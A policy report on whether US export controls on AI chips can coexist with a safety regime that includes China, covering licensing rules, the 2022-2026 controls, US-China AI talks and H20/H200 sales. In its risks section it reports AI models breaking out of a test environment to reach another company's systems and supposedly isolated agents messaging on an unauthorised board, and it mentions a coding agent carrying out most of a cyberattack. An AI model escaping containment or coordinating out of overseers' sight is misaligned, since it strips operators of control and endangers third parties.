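# Whether Export Controls on AI Chips Can Coexist with an International AI Safety Regime That Includes China

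## Chip export controls and what a safety regime would need from China

Export controls on AI chips forbid companies to supply advanced processors to certain foreign buyers, or require them to get a government licence first. The United States has applied such controls to all of China since October 2022. Advanced chips provide most of the compute, or processing power, used to train and run AI systems, so a country that cannot buy them has to settle for fewer or smaller AI projects.

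During the same years, many researchers and some governments have called on states to manage the severe risks of AI jointly through an AI safety regime, meaning a set of shared institutions, norms and rules. Such a regime would be hard to build without China. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, treat the United States and China as the only two "producer states" of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, and put their joint share of the computing power behind those models at about 90 per cent. The United States is trying to hold back the country whose cooperation it would most need, and AI policy researchers disagree about whether it can do this and still secure that cooperation.

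### Why governments can control advanced chips

Export controls work on goods that few suppliers can make. The credit insurer Atradius describes an AI hardware industry that depends on Nvidia in the United States for chip design, TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing and ASML in the Netherlands for lithography machines, which use light to draw circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML builds extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which are needed to mass-produce the most advanced processors. Each machine costs about $150 million, and most go to TSMC, Samsung and Intel. In *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin found lesser-known bottlenecks in industry data from about 2021: American firms held 96 per cent of the market for chip-design software, and two Japanese firms held 96 per cent of the market for machines that coat silicon wafers with light-sensitive material. Lin expects control over chip design to be harder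 to maintain than control over equipment, because software crosses borders more easily than a machine the size of a bus.

China has a chip designer, Huawei, and a manufacturer, SMIC, but SMIC has to use an older generation of lithography machines. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, expects TSMC to keep roughly a twofold advantage in transistor density through 2030. For now, Huawei is limited even more by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same processing power, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei's is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

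The distribution of existing chips is less lopsided, though still concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Part of China's share came through diversion, the movement of controlled chips to users or countries for which they had no licence. The median estimate is that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and that these made up roughly a third of all Chinese AI compute. That implies a national stock of some two million H100-equivalents, while a frontier training run takes tens of thousands of chips. The controls therefore probably limit how many large projects China can run at once and how many users it can serve, but they have not put frontier-scale training out of its reach.

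### How a licence works, and the controls up to May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. According to the Bureau's *About Licensing*, an exporter finds the product's classification number, checks the destination country, the end user and the intended use, and then looks for an exception to the licence requirement. If none applies, the exporter files an application. The Bureau has nine days to approve it, announce that it intends to refuse it, or send it to other departments. Defense, State and Energy may review any application and have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions or denial. If they disagree, the dispute goes up through a series of committees and can reach the President.

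The Bureau of Industry and Security's licensing regulation, *Part 750*, sets a 90-day limit for processing applications, but the clock stops while officials check a buyer's reliability or wait for assurances from a foreign government. A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and the Bureau can revoke it without notice. A foreign government that makes concessions in return for chip licences therefore has to trust the US government to keep issuing them.

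Under the foreign direct product rule, US controls can also cover chips that foreign companies make abroad using American technology, software or equipment. Few advanced factories could avoid using any of these. By Lin's figures, for example, two American firms made 91 per cent of one common type of machine for laying thin films on silicon.

Before 2022, the United States had mostly restricted sales to named Chinese companies such as Huawei. On October 7, 2022, it moved to controls on the technology itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to anyone in China. Most applications faced a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would refuse them by default. The Bureau said it wanted to hinder China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development,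 as well as its intelligence gathering and surveillance. The same rule covered equipment for making advanced chips.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections between processors, which put them just under the new thresholds. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts how the Bureau closed that gap in October 2023 by counting a chip's total processing performance and performance density, so that a slower connection no longer exempted a chip. The Bureau also clarified that a presumption of denial still leaves room to approve individual cases. The second Trump administration has since moved further from automatic refusal in its decisions on Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips.

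On January 15, 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended chip controls to most of the world. The United States and 18 close partners faced almost no restrictions, while China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes would be refused chips. Most other countries could buy chips up to a cap, which the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) puts at 50,000 H100-equivalents per country from 2025 to 2027. One aim was to stop China from getting compute through third countries, either by smuggling chips or by renting them remotely in data centres abroad.

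Companies never had to comply with the rule, because on May 13, 2025, two days before its requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier, and it promised a replacement. The direct controls on China stayed in force. Washington addressed remote access again in a November 2026 rule.

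### The risks, and three levels of cooperation

Advocates of a safety regime are concerned with catastrophic risks, above all cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control over AI systems. The evidence is most concrete for cyberattack. In 2025 a group that the American developer Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Advocates also fear that a capable model could guide people without specialist training through making a pathogen.

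Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot stop them. The closest thing to a warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the operators' poor containment and say the models followed their instructions. That explanation looks incomplete, because METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board.

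Governments can cooperate against these dangers at different levels. The shallowest is talks, in which they exchange information and warnings without binding themselves. For example, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. For the line to work, China would have to answer calls and report some accidents truthfully, but it would not have to limit what its laboratories build.

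Under shared norms, which go further, governments or laboratories adopt the same tests, thresholds or prohibitions but do not check one another. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same hacking tasks as leading American models. Moonshot had announced that within days it would publish the model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run or alter it. Moonshot and its American competitors would have had a shared norm if they had all promised to run those tests themselves and to withhold the weights of any model that scored above a set level, with each trusting the others' results.

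The deepest level is verified limits, under which states accept restrictions on AI development and each can check that the others comply. The usual example is a cap on the computation used in any one training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that such proposals focus on compute because large training runs draw so much power that outsiders can detect them, suppliers can deny chips to a violator, and engineers can count operations, whereas nobody has a comparable measure for data or ideas.

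The tools for verifying a treaty are far less developed than the proposals for one. Electricity readings can reveal a large computing cluster, but on their own they cannot distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and an owner can get at them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. Until then, verification would rely on inspectors, but the Congressional Research Service notes that US officials have had trouble inspecting even licensed Chinese buyers, although a buyer can lose its chips over a failed check.

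### The case that controls and cooperation conflict

The argument against combining chip controls with a safety regime runs as follows.

1. The United States restricts chips at least partly to keep China behind in AI.
2. A safety regime asks China to disclose what its laboratories are doing, to accept common tests and perhaps to accept limits.
3. A government that takes the regime for another means of holding it back has reason to refuse, because disclosure would show a rival where to press and limits could make its lag permanent.
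4. If China stays out, verification has a hole in it and shared norms lack the world's second largest AI developer.

American officials' own statements support the claim about motives and give Chinese officials grounds for suspicion of safety proposals. In a speech three weeks before the October 2022 rule, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, dropped the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead. ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained* quotes him as saying that in advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". When the Trump administration announced the end of the diffusion rule, it promised to "maintain global AI dominance".

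The strength of China's reason to refuse depends on what the regime demands. A country gives up little by warning a rival about an accident, and China agreed to the incident channel while the chip controls were in force. China would have more reason to refuse a cap on training runs, because if both countries stopped at the same size of model, the United States would still have several times as many chips to run its models.

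Verification would also have a large gap. China's two million H100-equivalents, ten per cent of the world's AI compute, are enough for many frontier training runs. On the median estimate, a third of them entered China illegally, so a register of licensed sales would miss that third. Huawei's chips are a further difficulty, because an American or Taiwanese company cannot put a meter into a processor that China designs and manufactures itself. Controls may push China towards such processors, but how much is uncertain, because Beijing has pursued self-sufficiency in semiconductors as official policy since 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips.

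Kimi K3 illustrates the problem with norms that don't include Chinese developers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Once its developer publishes the weights, an agreement among American and European laboratories to withhold similar models would not protect anyone from Kimi K3.

The argument does not show that China would cooperate if the controls ended. The Chinese government has other reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of data centres, some of which serve the military, and it could buy the chips and still refuse the tests.

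### The case that a lead helps

Supporters of controls answer that a safety agreement needs few parties, including a strong one. Two or three laboratories able to build the most dangerous systems can agree on precautions more easily than twenty can, and each additional party may cheat or fail to secure its models. Chip controls keep the number of such laboratories down. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that because the United States and a small group of allies are the only producers of advanced semiconductors, they can use export controls to limit proliferation, much as nuclear suppliers do with reactor technology.

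A lead also gives developers time to test their models and fix faults. A developer whose competitor is a few weeks behind risks losing first place with every week of testing, while one that is a year ahead can delay a release to fix a fault. The lead gives the United States bargaining power too, because China wants things that the United States can grant or withhold. The Congressional Research Service cites reports from 2025 that Beijing was pressing for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory. If the United States had already loosened them, it would have less to offer in return for inspections. *Export Control Loopholes* (McGuire, 2025), a former White House official's testimony to a House subcommittee, called controls on chips and chipmaking tools critical to keeping American leadership in AI.

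This reasoning assumes that a lead in chips becomes a lead in capability, and that the leader uses that lead for safety. Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026, but the gap in capability is much narrower. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leader also may not use its extra time for safety, because American laboratories race one another, and having a Chinese competitor a year behind does not slow their domestic rivals. Anthropic has made the fullest case for a lead.

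### Slowing a rival or preventing proliferation

Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what the controls are for. If the purpose is to slow a rival, China's conduct on safety doesn't matter, because a Chinese laboratory with excellent safeguards would still strengthen the Chinese economy and armed forces. Its success would be a reason to tighten the controls. If the purpose is to prevent proliferation, meaning the spread of dangerous capabilities to those who would misuse them or fail to secure them, a China that guarded its chips, tested its models and let others check could expect better access. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons similarly allows civilian nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons and accept inspection. Ansari discusses a proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement" on the same model.

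The existing rules address both proliferation and rivalry. In 2022 the Bureau was concerned about chips that help to design nuclear weapons and missiles, and about the speed of Chinese military planning. But the controls treat applicants mainly according to nationality. The 2022 exception to the presumption of denial was for chip factories in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries, and no Chinese company could earn it by good behaviour. The diffusion rule rewarded conduct in some other countries but offered China no such route. A country in the middle group could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington, and data-centre operators there could exceed the cap if they met security and reporting standards.

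The Bureau justified where it drew the line by arguing that China's policy of merging its civilian and military industries makes it hard to tell which goods will serve a weapons programme. An exporter cannot reward peaceful use it cannot confirm. The technology that would make verified limits possible would therefore weaken the argument for treating all Chinese buyers alike, but it would give American officials who simply want to stay ahead no reason to relax the controls.

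Governments and researchers have proposed three ways to handle this conflict. One is to keep controls and safety talks separate, so that neither government makes progress on one a condition for the other. Another is to widen the American lead first, then seek an agreement with China from a position of strength. The third is to give China access to more or better chips in return for limits on AI development that other states can verify.

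## US–China government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The Biden administration, and later the Trump administration, tried the first of these approaches, discussing AI risks with China but refusing to discuss chip controls in the same talks. Chinese officials objected but attended. The short record so far consists of one meeting and one statement on nuclear weapons in 2024, then three summits and a round of ministerial talks between May and November 2026. It is still the most direct evidence on whether the two policies can coexist, because the United States enforced its controls throughout and tightened them three days before the last summit.

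### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to begin government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, a month after the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export controls to Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, with colleagues from the agencies for science, industry, economic planning and the internet.

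American officials had told reporters before the meeting that US technology controls were not up for negotiation. They wanted to hear how China judges and manages the risks of advanced AI. The Chinese delegation raised the controls anyway. In its account of the meeting, China reported a stern objection to American restrictions on its AI industry and called for the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The White House called the discussion candid and constructive, and said the American side had complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The delegations issued no joint statement.

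When Jake Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the two governments discussed holding a second round at a suitable time, but they never held it, and neither published a reason. American officials complained that Beijing had sent diplomats instead of the technical specialists they had hoped for. The Chinese delegation had learned that the subject it cared about most was not open for discussion, and by the autumn Beijing was dealing with an administration that would leave office in January. The export controls may have contributed, but they can hardly be the whole explanation, since Xi had agreed to talks just after Washington tightened them.

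The only agreement of 2024 came on 16 November, at a summit in Lima, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment, and American officials had been urging China to join them. In this report's terms, the agreement is a shared norm. Both governments put it in writing, but neither can inspect the other's command system to check compliance. It also required little of either government, because neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

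China sometimes breaks off security talks to punish the United States. In July 2024 it suspended a separate series of talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, a grievance unrelated to chips. On 2 December, sixteen days after the Lima statement, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and added about 140 companies to its list of restricted buyers. China responded the next day with its own trade restriction, banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three materials used in electronics and weapons. It did not withdraw from the nuclear commitment in the Lima statement, which is what one would expect if it saw that commitment as serving its own interests.

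### A new dialogue, May to September 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials believe such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible argument to put to a sceptical American audience, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send people who disclose very little, and Chinese officials could read it because it appeared in a Hong Kong newspaper.

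The first session took place on 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and trade representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a way to communicate, well short of a treaty. Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks, although Beijing had asked for movement on those controls more consistently than for anything else. Li called the talks "not bad".

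The Americans had kept chips off the agenda, but the two governments were now discussing AI risk in the same forum as tariffs. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), called the New York session the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Finance and trade officials led the delegations, replacing the diplomats and security officials who had led them in Geneva. This gave the talks senior leaders who had other business to finish, but the Chinese officials discussing runaway AI agents would also have to respond to any new American trade restriction.

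Xi came to Washington for a state visit three days later. The White House then announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing's announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence". The timing also differed slightly, with Xinhua putting the next round of the dialogue in November and the White House promising an exchange "by November 2026". Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to make good use of these AI dialogues and to prevent the misuse of AI together, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

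Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and begins breaking into servers in Shanghai. Chinese defenders would see an intrusion from American addresses and might take it for an attack by the US government. American officials could use the incident channel to tell them that nobody had sent the agent and explain how to recognise it and shut it out. But Chinese officials might doubt this, because a government that had launched an attack could make the same claim. They would probably ask for evidence such as the agent's logs, which a laboratory may not want a rival to see.

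Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. It is unclear, for example, whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the July break-in at Hugging Face, an American company with users worldwide. The two governments have not published terms that would settle such questions.

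Chinese negotiators seem to have been aware of the gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the negotiations for *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US–China AI dialogue will discuss"). They explained that time had been very short in September and that both governments meant to take up the details in November. The article lists what remained open:

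- which risks count as major, and which behaviour by a model counts as serious loss of control
- which events a government must report, how quickly, and with what information
- what happens to a government that fails to report

The last of these would make the channel more than talks as defined here, because a government that accepts a consequence for staying silent has made a binding commitment. The American side gave no sign of wanting that. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

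On 10 November Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US–China Relations, an American non-profit. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reports him saying that, at Trump's direction, the administration had begun a new round of AI dialogue with China to protect both countries from emerging risks and prevent misunderstandings. He said the two governments were setting up the channel, so it was apparently not yet working more than six weeks after the summit.

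### The remote access rule of November 2026

Six days after that speech, the Commerce Department announced its broadest new restriction on Chinese access to chips since Trump returned to office. The rule covers remote access, which Chinese companies had been using to train models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

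Export law applies to goods, software and technology. A Malaysian company that rents out computing time does not ship a chip to China, so the rule regulates the chips in the data centre. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out two main requirements.

The first applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. These include companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, and their subsidiaries elsewhere. The threshold for "significant" is more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the Bureau's measure of a chip's power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, a few per cent of what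 a frontier training run takes. Data centres that pool their resources over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's compute across several sites.

The second requirement depends on the destination. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because the Bureau sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted from there to China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the sale. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries.

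A data centre in Norway shows how the two parts differ. Norway is not one of the five countries, so a supplier could sell chips to an operator there without a licence, even if the operator planned to rent 500 H100s to a company from Beijing. The supplier would need a licence if the operator planned to rent that company 1,000. In Malaysia, a local operator's supplier would need a licence in either case.

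Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau will review applications case by case, according to Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026). It may approve some, but nobody outside the administration yet knows how many. The rule took effect on 19 November, and public comments are open until January. It also formally repeals most of the AI diffusion rule, which the administration had stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier.

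The timing of the remote access rule had more to do with pressure in Washington than with China, whose conduct in the AI talks does not seem to have played a part. The Commerce Department was under attack over chips reaching China, amid a scandal surrounding Nvidia. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes the measure as a way for the department to push back. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule came amid predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress.

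According to the Bureau, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the Bureau issue a rule that it had not written. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, had proposed the incident channel to China in September and publicly praised the dialogue on 10 November. His department was writing new chip controls at about the same time. Washington kept the dialogue and the chip controls separate on the agenda, but the same people in its government were responsible for both.

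### Beijing's response and the Shenzhen summit

Two Chinese ministries condemned the rule on 17 November. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the application of US laws to other countries' business. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), he also said that it ran counter to the common understandings between the two sides. A commerce ministry spokesperson similarly said in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) that the rule departed from the consensus between the two heads of state. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted and asked for a return to consultation.

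These complaints show that the two governments disagree about whether new chip controls would break the leaders' understanding. Greer had said in September that chip controls were outside the talks, which left Washington free to tighten them. The Chinese ministries read the understanding as a general truce that new controls would break. But neither spokesperson threatened to end the AI dialogue, and the threatened countermeasures depended on what Washington did next.

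Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule came into force. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi warned Trump about Taiwan and said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI to guard against safety risks and keep the technology always under human control. It does not mention chips, whereas China's delegation in Geneva had made its objection to the controls a central part of its public account.

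Only the American version mentions an agreement between the two presidents to keep humans involved in military decisions. Bessent described it to the broadcaster CNBC the day after the meeting and counted it among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him giving two different scopes for the agreement. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would forbid a strike by a drone that picks its own target, but the second would probably allow it, because few armies would call one drone strike a major operation.

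Either version would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Both governments published the Lima statement, whereas Xinhua's account of Shenzhen reports Xi's general call for human control but no agreement on military decisions. The only outcome in that account that might cover AI is an "action plan" for a stable relationship, which the two sides agreed to draw up. Until China confirms what Bessent described, it is safer to treat it as one side's understanding of a conversation.

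The two presidents differed openly on international rules. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). China has its own governance bodies and wants other states to join them. The American government has accepted a standing dialogue and an incident channel with China, but it opposes global rules for AI. Kratsios's objection to global governance would limit cooperation even if Washington dropped every export control on chips.

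### The dialogue due in November

According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), Bessent had said in September that senior officials would hold the next AI session in Shenzhen in November. They were to discuss an emergency hotline and seek agreement on the main risks, such as AI agents that escape their operators' control. There appears to be no public record that this session took place. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit does not mention one, and in the remarks Reuters reported when he returned, Bessent spoke only of what the two presidents had agreed.

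The officials may have held the session without announcing it. They may have treated the presidents' exchange as the promised round, or postponed the session because of the new rule or a lack of time. Bessent's statement on 10 November that the administration had begun a new round of dialogue could refer to preparations or to a meeting. The evidence does not clearly favour any of these explanations. Neither government seems to have published a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one or the name of an office that would answer the call.

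The Board of Trade, a new body in which the two governments negotiate tariff cuts, came out of the same summits as the AI body. Unlike the AI body, it has had a first meeting that both the public and the participants know about. The board met by video on 13 November. Ng reports that China's commerce ministry announced the meeting within a week and said that the board's working group on agriculture would soon meet for the first time.

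### Keeping safety talks and chip controls apart

The policy analysts MacCarthy and Schonander propose a deliberate policy of technical exchange without bargaining, which the two governments have arrived at partly by accident. American and Chinese specialists would share what they know about making AI safe, and neither government would offer or demand changes to chip controls in return for taking part. For example, a method for keeping an AI agent inside its test environment protects everyone if everyone uses it, so the United States loses little by explaining one to China even while it refuses to sell China chips. Some exchanges would be harder to arrange, because a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid also partly shows how to attack one.

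Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommends parallel action, which requires even less of the other side. Each government would regulate its own laboratories out of self-interest, without waiting for a negotiated agreement. Neither would need to trust the other, at least for preventing accidents at home. The Chinese Communist Party has good reason to fear an AI system that its operators cannot stop, whatever export controls the US Bureau of Industry and Security imposes.

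Parallel action should work less well where a developer gains from a risky decision and people in other countries bear most of the harm, as can happen with open-weight models. Moonshot AI, for example, wins users around the world by publishing the weights of Kimi K3, and many of the companies that criminals might attack with it are outside China. Beijing would have less reason to stop Moonshot on its own initiative than to stop a laboratory whose agents might damage Chinese networks. Washington would likewise have less reason to stop American developers when most of the harm would occur abroad.

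Critics of separating the talks from chip controls can object that the separation works only because the talks have required so little of China. So far China has agreed to exchange views and to help build a channel whose duties nobody has published. The nuclear statement called for it to refrain from something it probably did not intend to do. None of this would slow Chinese AI labs, so Beijing could accept it under almost any chip controls.

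The objection is more serious for verified limits. To check a cap on training runs, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips China has and where they are, and American officials need the same information to enforce export controls. A full declaration would lead inspectors to China's smuggled chips, which investigators could then trace to the sellers. Chinese officials would be unlikely to sign such a declaration while Washington was still prosecuting smugglers and closing off suppliers. Negotiators would then have to discuss chip controls even if the subject was not on their agenda, at least to promise that nobody would use the inspectors' findings for enforcement.

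Shared norms fall somewhere in between. The two governments could agree on what counts as a major risk, the first item on the list Yuyuan Tantian published, without revealing how much compute either has. An agreement to withhold the weights of dangerous models would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones, because they rely more on publishing weights to compete. They might well ask for something in return, and access to better chips would be an obvious request.

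Defenders of separation can reply that governments usually start with easy subjects. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that quick results on farm trade could build trust, but he contrasted farm trade with AI and chip controls, which he considered contentious. The incident channel is the closest AI comes to an easy subject, and so far it has moved more slowly than the farm talks.

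The events of November 2026 count against the strongest claim of incompatibility, that China will not discuss AI safety with a country that is tightening controls on it. Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks on the day that a rule his ministries had condemned took effect. Advocates of a US lead go further and say that the lead brought China into the talks. The two years of talks provide little support for that claim, or for the idea that separation itself kept the talks going, because both governments had many other reasons to continue.

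The most important deal was the trade truce. The truce and China's suspension of its controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers depend on, were due to end on 10 November. In September the presidents extended the truce to 10 January 2027. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists other outcomes of the same summit: tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, Chinese purchases of American coal, crisis communications between the two militaries and controls on the chemicals used to make fentanyl. If China had walked out of the AI talks in November, it would have put some of this at risk. In 2024 the two governments had fewer such deals in progress, and the AI talks lapsed after one session. Chip controls were in force in both years, so they cannot explain the difference.

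It is also too early to know how much the new rule will hurt. When the presidents met, no Chinese company had yet lost access to a data centre under the rule, whose 90-day deadline falls in mid-February. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal to test the relationship. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they may decide the truce's future. A harder test of separation would come if the truce lapsed, Chinese developers lost their rented chips, and an AI system then caused an accident that one government had to report to the other.

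## Sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China

While American negotiators were refusing to discuss chip controls with China, the Trump administration relaxed two of them. It let Nvidia sell China the H20 in August 2025 and the much more powerful H200 that December, each time in exchange for a share of the revenue. These decisions were a partial natural experiment. Loosening the controls should have made Beijing more cooperative if they keep China out of a safety regime, and Chinese companies should have rushed to buy the chips if the controls hold back Chinese AI. Nvidia and its competitor AMD applied to sell China millions of chips, but very few arrived, largely because the Chinese government blocked them.

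### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the US export limits of October 2023. It performs about a sixth as many operations per second as an H100, but its faster memory suits it to inference (running a finished model for users). In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20, and sales stopped. In August it granted the licence in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again* (Hashim, 2025) calculates that $15 billion of sales would bring the government $2.25 billion, and objects that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Chinese regulators suspected backdoors in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it.

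Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to China, this time with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. The Justice Department had just arrested two businessmen in a case about smuggling the chip there. The prosecutor described the H200 as "the building blocks of AI superiority", according to *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours strict controls.

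The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of the H200. A law firm's account on JD Supra puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 21,000. An H200 scores about 15,800, the same as an H100, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score far above the threshold.

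Under the export conditions, a supplier could export to China no more than half of what it sold to American customers. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that Washington raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range at the same time. Since chips made in Taiwan had to enter the United States for testing, the government could collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff and avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes. None of the published conditions concerned AI safety. Chinese laboratories did not have to test their models for dangerous capabilities, for example, or promise to withhold the weights of models that failed.

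According to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), the Bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties by 11 May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon lists both companies as having ties to the Chinese military. The approved chips have roughly as much processing power as Huawei's expected output for 2026. They would have increased China's end-of-2025 stock of about two million H100-equivalents by more than 40%, and the full 3.4 million would have more than doubled it.

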